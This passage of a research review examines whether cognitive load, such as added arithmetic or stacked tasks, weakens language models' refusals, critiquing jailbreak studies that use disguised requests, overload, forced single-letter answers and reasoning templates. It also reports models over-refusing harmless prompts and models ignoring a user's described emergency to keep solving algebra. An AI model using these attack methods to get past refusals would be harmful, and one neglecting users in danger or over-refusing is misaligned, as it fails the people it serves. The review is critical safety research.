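The score also hardly changes with difficulty. Harder maths problems lowered accuracy by 16.9 points and harder analogies lowered it by 56.6, but each moved the score by only about 6% of the usual gap between low and high load, up for maths and down for analogies. Gupta and colleagues intended this, since they set out to measure presentation separately from difficulty. But an experimenter testing whether more arithmetic weakens refusals more would vary the sums from one digit to ten, and the score might not reflect that change.

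### When a standing rule lapses

Refusing a harmful request is more like keeping to a rule while doing something else than like counting. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested this with formatting rules, such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas or ending with a particular phrase. The study borrows from psychology the idea of prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later, such as buying milk on the way home.

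Each prompt asked for a piece of writing and gave a format rule. Mittal then added other work after the words "Additionally, please also complete the following", and used simple programs to check whether the whole answer obeyed the rule. The maths problems were school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection. The table gives the percentage of answers that obeyed the rule.

| Added work | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
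|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| One trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| One maths problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three maths problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five maths problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |

Five maths problems lowered compliance by 17 to 19.5 points, the largest fall in the study. But DeepSeek and Llama followed the rule more often with three problems than with one, and the estimates for five problems are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 54% to 80% for o4-mini. The effect was also not limited to arithmetic. A single multiple-choice question from a general knowledge and reasoning test lowered DeepSeek's compliance to 77.4%, a slightly larger fall than a maths problem caused.

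Mittal read 187 cases in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a rule it had followed without the task. In one, a user asked for a rap ending with "Peace!" and nothing after it, then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the rap with "Peace!" and put the summary underneath. In another, a user asked for exactly three dog names as bullet points, then for the answer to a sum. The model gave three names, then set out its working as another list, which the checking program counted as extra bullet points.

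The models seem to have applied the rule only to the task it came with, as many people would, though Mittal classes these cases as forgetting. Four of the study's five failure categories, covering 169 of the 187 cases, describe a model that follows the rule in one part of the answer but not in another. The added task made the rule ambiguous as well as harder to remember.

Adding a maths problem affected compliance with prohibitions least. It made no difference to how often o4-mini and Llama avoided commas, and it never made any model more likely to use a forbidden word. Compliance with rules about how to end or structure an answer fell most, by up to 50 points, although there were only six prompts for each type of rule. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a prohibition at every token, whereas it has to retain an instruction about a closing phrase until it has finished everything else.

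#### What the reminders changed

In another version of the prompts, Mittal put the rule first, under a heading in capitals, and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than with no added task. However, this version also left out the original writing task, so the model had only the maths or trivia to do. Much of the improvement may have come from the model having one fewer task and a rule that clearly applied to the remaining one.

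A smaller experiment by Mittal better isolates the effect of the closing reminder. Mittal gave models up to five rules at once and kept the prompt the same except for the reminder. The reminder raised average compliance by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, though compliance fell in some conditions.

#### The fall from 93% to 27%

Mittal also measured whether following a format rule makes models worse at maths, and highlights a fall in o4-mini's accuracy from 93% on single problems without a rule to 27% on sets of three problems with a rule. Mittal did not test sets of three without a rule, so there is no way to tell how much of the fall the rule caused.

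On single problems, adding a rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy only to 86%. On sets of five problems with a rule, it scored 54%, twice its score on sets of three, which load does not easily explain. Mittal suggests that the model spent its reasoning on the format at the expense of the maths. Or it may sometimes have run out of tokens, because Mittal limited its output to 2,048 and o4-mini's hidden reasoning counts towards that limit.

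### How close is this to a lapsed safety rule?

A format rule, such as writing in capitals, is the closest harmless parallel to a safety rule because both are meant to hold whatever else the model is doing. The model has to keep using capitals while solving a problem about balloons, just as it has to keep refusing to help with a nerve agent while doing a page of sums, without a reminder in either task. If other work made models drop standing rules of every kind, they would probably refuse less reliably too.

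But a format rule is part of the user's message, whereas a model's tendency to refuse comes mostly from its training. In an ordinary chat, there may be no written safety rule for added sums to push further back in the text. The sums could still make the request harder to recognise as harmful, and recognising harm takes more judgement than avoiding commas.

The timing also differs. Yamaguchi and colleagues pointed out that a chat model that writes no reasoning trace decides whether to refuse before its first visible token. A closing phrase comes at the end of the answer. Many of Mittal's rules also conflict with the added work, since worked solutions usually contain commas and lists. Refusing doesn't conflict with arithmetic in this way, because a model can add up numbers without answering the harmful request next to them.

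The parallel is closer when a company writes safety rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message, because the model has to keep following them as other text accumulates. In a study by Gamage that Kutomanov reviews, Mistral Large 3 followed 73% of the prohibitions in its system prompt at the fifth turn of a conversation and only 33% at the sixteenth, but it continued to carry out every action that the prompt required. This is the reverse of Mittal's pattern, in which prohibitions held and required endings lapsed. A refusal's resemblance to a ban on commas therefore doesn't show that it is safe from load.

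### How errors grow as rules pile up

A model that follows many rules at once can fail often even if each rule suffers only a little. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed a single format rule 94% of the time. With ten rules it followed each one 85% of the time, but all ten together only 21% of the time. This is almost what multiplication predicts for ten independent rules, since

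0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20.

Mittal's most dramatic results also look smaller when calculated per rule. When o4-mini had five format rules, it obeyed all of them in 55% of answers without maths and 32.5% with three maths problems. If the rules were independent and equally hard, compliance with each one would have fallen from about 89% to 80%. With a single rule, three maths problems lowered compliance only from 100% to 97%.

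Kutomanov's more basic objection to experiments of this kind is that format rules all shape the same text, so each new one makes the others harder to satisfy. In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines of code under 80 characters 97% of the time when this was the only rule, but 2% when it had five other style rules to follow. The model may have reached a limit of its own, or the six rules together may be a much harder task.

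Kutomanov therefore designed rules that don't constrain one another. The model copies a text made of random words and replaces certain words with others, for example every "river" with "lamp". A program checks every replacement. From 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, Kutomanov estimated that the model could follow 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the estimate fell to 18 or 19.

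The number of rules was a poor guide to how hard the task was. With the same eight rules, GPT-4o mini made about half the replacements correctly when the text used only eight different words, but nearly all of them when it used 64, although that text was longer. Accuracy barely changed early in an answer, but past a certain point the odds of a correct replacement fell about fourteenfold each time the position in the text doubled. If refusals behaved this way, a few sums might have no effect while a few more had a large one, and an experiment with only two levels of load could easily miss the change.

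A month later, Kutomanov went back to these answers and found that most of the errors came from GPT-4o mini losing its place in the text. It skipped lines, went back to earlier ones or repeated a line hundreds of times. The original scoring counted the replacements it missed this way as failures to follow a rule. At most 16% of the recorded failures were wrong replacements made while the model still had its place. When it kept its place, it made the right replacement about 95% of the time.

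Kutomanov then measured seven models from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA with a method that separates these errors. The number of rules at which a model would get half the replacements right ranged from 10 to 36. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 37 or 38, because both the standard and the statistical model had changed. The models also made different kinds of errors. As the number of rules grew, three models got better at keeping their place and two got worse.

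The new method also counts misfires, in which a model applies a rule to a word that the rule doesn't cover. Dipankar Sarkar noticed these in the published data from GPT-4o mini, in answers that kept their line structure. In two thirds of the answers with wrongly changed words, the model made every required replacement correctly, so the original scoring treated them as perfect. With only one rule, wrongly changed words outnumbered missed replacements by more than 20 to 1, partly because far more words could be changed by mistake than needed replacing. The equivalent for a safety rule is over-refusal. A model doing a second task might refuse harmless requests more often, even if it still refuses all the harmful ones.

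## Do the studies of overloaded models show that load weakens refusals?

Emura and Sugawara cited two papers for their remark that limited resources degrade safety mechanisms, and other researchers have since published similar work. All of these papers report that models give harmful answers more often when a prompt overloads them. But the researchers were testing attacks and wanted harmful answers by any means that worked, so they usually changed several things in the prompt at once.

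No published study appears to meet all four conditions for showing that load weakens refusals. Researchers would have to vary the load while keeping the wording and disguise of the harmful request the same, and include a matched control with the same extra text but no second task. They would also have to check that the model did the second task, and find that refusals fall steadily as the load rises.

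### Overload without a second task

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Overload*, took the idea of overload from psychology and applied it to models in three ways: writing in other languages, veiling the request in indirect expressions, and making the model reason from an effect back to its cause. None of these gave the model a second task. With these methods they got harmful answers from every model they studied, including Llama 2 and the ChatGPT of the time, and existing defences hardly helped.

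All three methods change the request itself. A model may answer a veiled request because it doesn't recognise the harm, and that could happen however much spare capacity it has. This paper is one of the two that Emura and Sugawara cite, but its methods are closer to disguising the request than to overloading the model.

### Harmless questions under stacked tasks

Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024) used extra tasks in *Cognitive Overload Attack* and modelled their design on the dual-task experiment from psychology. They described the work again in *Working Memory Attack on LLMs*, the 2025 workshop paper that Emura and Sugawara cite.

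They first took 100 harmless questions from a standard chatbot benchmark and asked each one plainly, then at six levels of load. Each level added a task to those from the level before, and the model had to write out all of them before it answered the question. Three judge models scored the answers from 0 to 10.

Scores fell significantly (*t* = 3.12, *p* = 0.0048). To test this, Upadhayay and colleagues paired each level with the next one up. The reported figures fit 24 such pairs, from four models at six steps, starting with the plain question. When the differences between neighbouring levels are added up, every score except the first and last cancels out:

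(*s*₀ − *s*₁) + (*s*₁ − *s*₂) + … + (*s*₅ − *s*₆) = *s*₀ − *s*₆.

The average difference therefore shows only that models did worse under the heaviest load than on the plain question, not that each added task made them worse. According to the workshop paper, the average score at the fourth level fell for one model and rose for others.

The plain question was also a poor baseline because, at every level of load, the researchers disguised the question as well, so the model had to work out what it was before answering. In a related test, they asked models to write code to draw an owl. Disguising the request, without adding any tasks, was enough to make Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro fail to write the code.

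Load also rose with the length of the text. Upadhayay and colleagues measured load by the number of irrelevant tokens a model writes before it reaches the question. By that measure, more load always means more text, so the two can't be varied separately. These experiments lack a control like Emura and Sugawara's noisy single task, in which the model reads the sums but ignores them.

The researchers scored only the answers to the questions, not the extra tasks, and they list this as a limitation. A model that skipped the extra tasks or answered them with nonsense would still have counted as loaded.

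In a preliminary test on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, each task, including a multiplication exercise, lowered the scores when added on its own. This was the only test in the work that used arithmetic without the other tasks, and its questions were harmless.

### The same tasks with harmful questions

Upadhayay and colleagues then swapped in harmful questions, 232 from the Forbidden Question Set and 100 from JailbreakBench. The lowest attack success rate was 49%, for Gemini 1.0 Pro on JailbreakBench. The highest was for Claude 3 Opus, which gave harmful answers to all 232 questions from the Forbidden Question Set (the papers report this as 99.99%). Newer models have replaced all the ones they tested.

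Before the attack, another model reworded each harmful question in several ways. The researchers then disguised the rewordings and put the extra tasks in front of them. As a control, they sent the original and reworded questions without the disguise or the tasks, and the models refused. Rewording alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result, but the researchers didn't test the disguise or the tasks on their own.

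| | No extra tasks | Extra tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Question in plain words | Models refused | No test |
| Question disguised | No test | Attack success of 49% to 100% |

The disguise, the tasks or the combination could account for the whole difference. The top right cell matters most for the question about arithmetic, because it would show whether a model stops refusing an undisguised harmful request when it is also given other tasks.

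Some of the other results suggest that much of the attack's success came from disguising the harmful questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was very good at detecting the hidden questions, and none of the six original levels of load worked on it. The researchers had to devise new tasks by trial and error and also change the disguise before they reached a 53% success rate on JailbreakBench. A defender of the resource account could reply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more capacity, which would fit the researchers' observation that it handled one awkward kind of text unusually well.

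They also sent the attack prompts to Llama Guard 2, a small model that only labels text as safe or unsafe, and it completely failed to recognise them as harmful. Llama Guard didn't have to do any of the tasks, so load can't explain its failure. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adjacent Words, Divergent Intents*, similarly found that a safety filter was less likely to catch a harmful request when they interleaved it with a harmless one.

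Gemini 1.0 Pro's results are hard to explain with the resource account. It and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the first models to fail at drawing, so it should have been among the easiest to overload into giving harmful answers. But it had the lowest attack success rate on both collections. It may have been unable to write an answer coherent enough for a judge to call harmful, which would lower its attack success rate even if it never refused. The published tables count only successful attacks, so we can't tell from them whether a failed attack ended in a refusal or an incoherent answer.

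The success rates also depend on the judge. GPT-4 judged most of the answers, including its own, and Llama 3 judged its own answers on the first collection. Upadhayay and colleagues warn that the results vary significantly between judges, and that giving the judge "neutral" as a third option lowers the success rate. They did not have people evaluate the answers.

### Where the multiplication came in

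Multiplication first appeared at the fifth of the six levels. The earlier tasks were writing exercises that needed no calculation. The table shows the total number of successful attacks that Upadhayay and colleagues report at each level, for six models on the first collection and five on the second.

| Level of load | Forbidden Question Set | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 612 | 69 |
| 2 | 228 | 61 |
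| 3 | 221 | 125 |
| 4 | 114 | 83 |
| 5 (adds multiplication) | 23 | 61 |
| 6 | 37 | 22 |
| Total | 1,235 | 421 |

The attack didn't need arithmetic to succeed. On the first collection, 1,175 of the 1,235 successes (95%) came before the model had any multiplication to do, as did 338 of the 421 (80%) on the second. Claude 3 Opus gave 213 of its 232 harmful answers to the first collection at the lightest load.

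The researchers stopped testing a question once it had produced a harmful answer, so the questions that reached the higher levels were mostly those that had resisted the lower ones. The small number of successes at level five could therefore mean either that multiplication has little effect or that only the hardest questions were left. On JailbreakBench, Llama 3 gave 23 of its 92 harmful answers at level five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 21 of its 93. Multiplication may have led to those answers, but any other change that gave the attack another try might have done the same.

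The stopping rule also makes the paper's main graph misleading. The graph shows attack success climbing as load increases, but it plots the running total of successes, which can never go down. Suppose that load made no difference at all and that each level had the same 20% chance of drawing out a harmful answer. Out of 100 questions, the first level would succeed on 20, the second on 16 of the remaining 80, and the third on about 13 of the remaining 64. After six levels the total would be 74, since

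1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74.

The graph would still rise at every step. The actual attack had even more chances to succeed, because the researchers took several rewordings of each question through the levels and counted the question as a success if any of them worked. With three rewordings and the same 20% chance on each attempt, the overall chance of success would be about 98%.

The rewordings also make it impossible to calculate a success rate for each level from the table. A success at level one may have come on a second rewording, after the first had failed at all six levels. To find out whether refusals fall as load rises, an experimenter would have to ask every question at every level and count the refusals at each one.

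Upadhayay and colleagues also acknowledge that they kept the tasks in the same order throughout. Whenever they gave a model both multiplication and a harmful question, they therefore also gave it four other exercises.

### Long prompts against short ones

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models*, came closer to isolating load. They gave 520 harmful requests to two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. Their high-load prompts were long and contained several tasks and redundant context, while their low-load prompts were short and had a single goal. The smaller model refused 21.54% of requests in the low-load version and 4.04% in the high-load version. The larger model refused 29.23% (152 requests) in the low-load version and 0.58% (three requests) in the high-load version.

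In these prompts, Huang and colleagues combined the load with a particular wording of the request and a template that steers the model's reasoning. An ablation later in the paper, which removes parts of this attack, gives refusal rates of 4.04% and 0.58% for the full attack. The low-load figures are the rates for the attack without its load. The table shows the refusal rates, in per cent, when they changed one part at a time.

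| Version of the attack | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 4.04 | 0.58 |
| Load removed | 21.54 | 29.23 |
| Wording changed | 37.50 | 15.77 |
| Template removed | 42.69 | 16.73 |

This comparison is better than the one in Upadhayay and colleagues' work because both sides included the other parts of the attack. Load made less difference than wording or the template in the smaller model, but more than either in the larger one. This comparison is the best evidence from these attack studies that a busier prompt can lower refusals. However, the load was added to a prompt that already undermines refusals, and its effect on a plain request could be much smaller.

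The high-load prompts also differed from the low-load ones in length, number of goals and amount of irrelevant material. Huang and colleagues did not test a version with the same text but no tasks to do, and they did not score the other tasks. They don't mention arithmetic. When they removed the load from only one part of the prompt, refusal rates were between 1% and 10%, higher than for the full attack and lower than with no load. This hints at a gradual effect, but they did not increase load in known steps.

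The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't assist". If a model did the harmless parts of a long prompt and left out the harmful part without saying so, this method would count it as having complied. A separate judge checked the answers to the full attack and found that 94% of attempts on the smaller model and 96% on the larger one produced harmful answers. The paper has no such figures for the low-load prompts, so harmful answers to those prompts may have risen by less than refusals fell.

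Wording is a particular concern because it can have a large effect. In another of their experiments, which used much simpler prompts, changing only the wording of the request cut the 14-billion-parameter model's refusals from 96.35% to 11.73%. That is almost five times the effect of load on the same model, so a small difference in phrasing between the long and short prompts could account for a good part of the result. The reworded simple prompts also got fewer refusals (11.73%) than the low-load version of the attack (21.54%), even though the attack used a template designed to prevent refusals, so details of the prompt that weren't being tested can apparently change the refusal rate by ten points.

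### Naming a resource without measuring it

Most of this work attributes weaker refusals to the extra tasks using up some limited resource in the model. According to Upadhayay and colleagues, a model with little working memory left falls back on what it learned before its safety training, because this takes less effort than applying safety rules. They don't measure that effort. A standard transformer does the same number of steps for each token whether it is refusing or complying, and a refusal is usually much shorter than a detailed harmful answer, so it isn't obvious that complying takes less effort. Upadhayay and colleagues also suggest that the model's aims compete with each other, or that its safety training doesn't cover unusual prompts, and neither of these explanations depends on a limited resource.

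Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) write in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that reasoning resources are finite, so a model that uses them on complex tasks has less left for reasoning about safety. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about written safety policies, on prompts that combined up to three elements. They report that the attack success rate rose from 14.3% with one element to 71.4% with all three.

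These percentages represent one and five of the seven categories of harm. Shida and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each category, but their table gives the number of categories in which the attack succeeded, and they don't explain how many of the ten prompts had to succeed for a category to count. With only seven categories in each group, the difference isn't statistically significant (Fisher's exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.10).

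Of the three elements, only the instruction that the model rate its own answer resembles a second task. Adding it to the first element raised the number of successful categories from one to five, while adding the remaining element instead raised it only to two. Using all three did no better than the best pair. Shida and colleagues conclude that rating its own answer takes up resources the model would otherwise have used for safety.

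The pattern fits that idea, but they didn't test the rating task on its own or replace it with an unrelated task of similar size. An instruction to rate an answer implies that there will be one, which could push the model towards complying without using up any resource. They also didn't measure the resource, and instead infer the shortage from the harmful answers it is supposed to explain. GPT-OSS-20B writes a reasoning trace, so they could have counted the tokens it spent on safety and checked whether the number fell when they added the rating task.

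Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StructBreak*, used disguised requests to extend the overload claim to models that read images, including GPT-5. Unlike the others, they looked for the limited resource inside the model. In two smaller open models, they found that attention to the safety instructions in the system prompt fell sharply while the models processed the images. Attention weights have a fixed total, so the images and the instructions do compete for attention. But the result shows only that attention and refusals fell together, since the disguise could have prevented refusals even if attention had not fallen. The average attack success rate of 92% is also inflated, because Luo and colleagues kept only images that had already succeeded against a test model, and all three test models were among the six they then attacked.

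A more direct test is to reduce a model's computation and see whether it refuses less. Unlike an ordinary transformer, a recurrent-depth model runs its layers several times for each token, and researchers can cut the number of loops. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) did this with three Ouro models. With fewer loops, the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well. Their scores on maths problems fell somewhat, and their tendency to refuse fell the most.

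In all three models, refusal fell much faster than harm detection. It also fell faster than maths ability, though this difference was statistically clear only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. That model's retained share of refusal was 24 percentage points lower than its retained share of maths ability (95% interval 5 to 43 points).

This gives the resource account some support, because it shows that a shortage of computation can weaken refusals while leaving other abilities mostly intact. But it isn't a dual-task experiment, and giving a model sums to do doesn't remove any of its layers or loops.

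### Extra text and disguise, taken separately

If load came with extra text in all these studies, the effect of extra text alone matters. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks in plain words and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding that the agents could ignore. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate.

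So extra text can raise or lower refusals even without a second task, and researchers who don't use a matched control could mistake this for an effect of load. More refusals may not always mean more caution, though. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, since the agents were also failing at harmless tasks.

Length is a less convincing explanation for Upadhayay and colleagues' results. The stacked tasks took up a few thousand tokens, whereas GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast changed gradually, and only after 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of padding. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but it again suggests that the disguise mattered more than the amount of text.

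*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. It tested two safety-tuned versions of a small DeepSeek reasoning model on long texts that contained a harmful aim. Both were safe 100% of the time when the text stated the aim outright, but they were less reliable when they had to piece it together from fragments. They had also become much too cautious, refusing 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts in a separate test, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

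Upadhayay and colleagues count the effort of seeing through a disguised request as part of the load. By that definition, it is fair to say that load weakens refusals. But the definition combines two claims that need different evidence. A model may miss a harmful request because the request is hard to find, which tells us little about whether the model would miss a plainly worded one next to a page of sums.

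### What about newer models, and arithmetic itself?

There appears to be no published repeat of these overload experiments on models released in 2026. The old success rates are a poor guide to how such models would do, partly because a refusal no longer always comes from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the model's own written refusals from blocks by filters that the provider runs before and after it. On one set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, a filter blocked 17.4% of those sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Such a filter doesn't do the user's arithmetic, so an experimenter who counted its blocks as refusals could miss an effect of arithmetic on the model.

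In the same paper, newer models refused between 59.7% and 98.4% of the prompts in several collections of harmful requests. At the top of that range, an experimenter would need many prompts, or more ambiguous ones, to detect a small drop in the refusal rate.

Refusals can still fall sharply in current models when the setting changes. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), a group of models refused 73% to 84% of harmful requests in text but only 18% to 25% when they were controlling a simulated robot. On a physical robot, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol never refused in 201 trials, though they had refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text. The paper attributes the drop to safety training that doesn't carry over to robot control, although the result could also be read as overload because controlling a robot is demanding. It rules out missing information, because the models refused far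 more often when they got the same list of objects in a text conversation.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a further reason to be careful about attributing weaker refusals to workload. It compared ordinary conversations with ones in which the model could use a software tool. With the tool, the models kept much of their information about which requests were harmful, but they turned it into refusals differently, and attacks could disrupt those refusals more easily. Much of this change appeared when the tool was merely available, before the model had been given any extra task. An experimenter who compared only plain chat with tool use might have attributed the whole change to workload.

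There also appears to be no published experiment that combines arithmetic alone with plainly worded harmful requests. Kutomanov's October 2026 review of experiments on models under load lists one with a parallel arithmetic task, which is Mittal's study of formatting rules. None of the studies in the review measured refusals of harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues asked models to multiply two numbers silently, but they also used only harmless problems. Among the attack studies, the closest test was Upadhayay and colleagues' fifth level, which combined multiplication with four other exercises and a disguised question.

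## Does the other task use up resources, or change the model's aim?

A second task also indicates what kind of answer the user wants. Someone who sends a page of sums presumably wants totals, and a refusal doesn't fit that pattern. If there is a harmful request among the sums, the model may answer it too, even though it has plenty of computation left to recognise the harm. This explanation, the aim account, is the main rival to the resource account. It implies that the difficulty of the sums matters much less than the kind of answer they call for.

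### Two ways for safety training to fail

The idea goes back to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two reasons why models trained to refuse sometimes comply.

They call the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. If an instruction rules out a refusal, the model must either disobey it or give the harmful answer.

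The second is mismatched generalisation. Models learn language from far more varied text than developers use in safety training, so they can carry out many kinds of request that the safety training never covered. Such a request may not trigger a model's tendency to refuse, even though the model understands it well enough to answer.

A dual task could cause either failure. An instruction to return totals competes with refusing, and Wei and colleagues say that safety training may not cover a message full of unrelated requests.

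One of their experiments nearly has a matched control. They gave GPT-4 rules about wording that made refusing awkward, and it answered requests that it normally turned down. When they reversed the rules, it gave no harmful answers. The reversed rules gave GPT-4 about as much to keep track of, so the effect came from what the rules required.

Later researchers, including Upadhayay and colleagues, often mix these ideas with the resource account. Shida and colleagues even present the experiment that they explained by limited resources as evidence of mismatched generalisation. A rise in harmful answers fits all these accounts, so it doesn't show which is right.

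### Algebra in an emergency

*MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would stop doing maths when the user was in danger. Its 150 scenarios combine ten algebra problems with 15 descriptions of the user's situation, at five levels of urgency ranging from sitting in a loud airport to falling with a failed parachute. After each description, the user says "Anyway" and asks for help with the assignment. None of the requests is harmful, so the study measures neglect of an emergency rather than compliance with a dangerous request.

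Llama-3.1-8B stopped doing the maths more often as the urgency rose, in nearly 80% of cases at the top levels. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-nano almost never stopped, and still solved more than 90% of the problems at the highest level. When a user mentioned a numb face and a smell of burnt toast, which many people take as signs of a stroke, Qwen3-32B started solving the polynomial without first responding to the symptoms.

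Lanzeray and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it had no box, the frame that maths-trained models usually put around a final answer. They acknowledge that a model can refuse in words and still print a box, or solve the problem without one. They checked some of the answers by hand.

A bigger problem is that the measure doesn't account for warnings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often told the user to call for help, solved the problem, and then repeated the warning. These answers contain a box, so they count the same as answers with no warning. They also show that a model can recognise an emergency and do difficult algebra in the same answer.

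How a study scores refusals can change its conclusions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared an AI judge with a simple program that looks for typical refusal phrases. Using the program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

#### Load or priority?

*MortalMATH* can't show whether the models that kept working on the math were overloaded or had the wrong priorities. All ten problems had the same difficulty rating, and Lanzeray and colleagues did not test an easy sum instead. They also had no control in which the problem was present but the model didn't have to solve it. Perhaps the algebra left Qwen3-32B too little capacity to notice the danger, or perhaps the model gave priority to the request for homework help. The word "Anyway" also signals that the previous subject can be dropped.

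A model may miss an emergency even when it has no maths to do. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), a small test with conversations about caregiving, four models detected an average of 37% of explicit signs of a crisis and 14% of indirect ones.

Llama may have done better partly because it refuses readily in general. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* that models judge requests by how alarming they sound and pay too little attention to their consequences. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 43% of the harmless requests that were worded alarmingly. It might stop doing algebra for the same reason when a user mentions a cobra bite.

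The best evidence about priorities comes from a test that varied the system prompt. Telling the model to put the user's safety first made Llama and Gemini stop more often, although the algebra was no easier, so a lack of capacity does not explain all of their earlier failures to stop. The same prompt had little effect on Qwen3-32B.

### Does maths training teach models to carry on?

Lanzeray and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards only the correct ones, may teach a model to finish the problem whatever else is in the message, because stopping never earns a reward. They present this as a hypothesis, since they don't know exactly how companies trained the models. GPT-4.1-nano fits the hypothesis poorly. They class the model as a reasoning model, but OpenAI released it as a chat model that writes no reasoning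 trace.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out when such training should make a model less safe. In their analysis, the trained model gives a response of type *r* with probability

*p*\*(*r*) ∝ *p*(*r*) · exp(*g*(*r*)/β),

where *p*(*r*) is its probability before training, *g*(*r*) is its chance of earning the reward, and β is how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. If a response's chance of earning the reward is unrelated to its safety, training leaves average safety unchanged.

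In an emergency, however, the two conflict. Suppose a model stops 80% of the time and solves the problem the other 20%, and that β is 0.5. Training on such prompts would multiply the weight of solving by e² ≈ 7.4, so the model would stop only about 35% of the time. Ordinary maths training presumably contains few emergencies, so the real effect depends on how much the habit of finishing problems carries over to them.

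Cho and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models on five collections of harmful requests before and after training on maths or code. Training with verifiable rewards lowered the share of harmful answers by 3 percentage points on average, while training models to imitate worked solutions raised it by 25 points. But the fall came mainly from a maths model that gave harmful answers to 63% of requests in the largest collection before training. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which refused far more often before training, the share on the same collection rose from 9.9% to 15.7%.

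Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found a much larger effect. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests in StrongREJECT, but reasoning models developed from them did so for 60% to 95%. Some of these models learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, and their results are hard to reconcile with Cho and colleagues' average. One possible reason for the difference is that Yong and Bach set a low threshold for harm, 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

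When asked, the same reasoning models still labelled 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe, yet they often complied even with no arithmetic in the prompt. If a model's priorities have shifted in this way, it will also comply when the harmful request comes with arithmetic. An experimenter who didn't test the request alone could wrongly blame the arithmetic.

### When the answer must be a single letter

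Changing the form of the required answer can almost eliminate refusals without adding much work. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also asked each question in open-ended form, without the options, ten times for Llama-3.1-8B and eight times for Qwen3-8B.

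Llama refused about 10% of the time when the questions were open-ended, and Qwen just over 1%. Llama refused some questions in at least six of its ten attempts. When the models had to reply with a single letter, they almost never refused, even on those questions. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they had never refused.

The multiple-choice version is longer because it includes four options. To check whether the extra text mattered, Epifantsev and colleagues kept the question and options the same and changed only the instructions. They used 154 questions that Llama had usually refused in open form but got right in multiple-choice form. Telling Llama to reply with a letter reduced the probability that it would start with "I", the first word of nearly all its refusals, from about 50% to about 5%. Merely describing the question as multiple choice had a much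 smaller effect.

Writing one letter takes less work than writing an explanation, so heavy load probably didn't cause the drop in refusals. The result shows that changing the required output can be enough to suppress refusals, but it comes from two small models and doesn't rule out a separate effect of load. A letter also reveals less than a full explanation, so refusing may be less important.

#### What happens inside the model

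In Llama, which has 32 layers, the correct multiple-choice letter became much more likely between layers 15 and 18. When questions were in open form, the signal to refuse built up gradually between layers 11 and 25. Epifantsev and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the refusal direction, where 1 means perfect alignment. The similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 for often-refused questions in open form, below 0.04 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, and about 0.03 for harmless prompts.

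They then switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of starting with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. This suggests that choosing a letter interferes with refusing, but these heads explain only a small part of the effect. In Qwen, switching off the equivalent heads didn't restore refusals.

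An answer has only one first token, so it can't start with both a letter and a refusal. This limit is closer to Pashler's bottleneck in choosing a response than to Kahneman's shared capacity. The scarce resource is a place in the answer, and a harder question wouldn't make it any scarcer.

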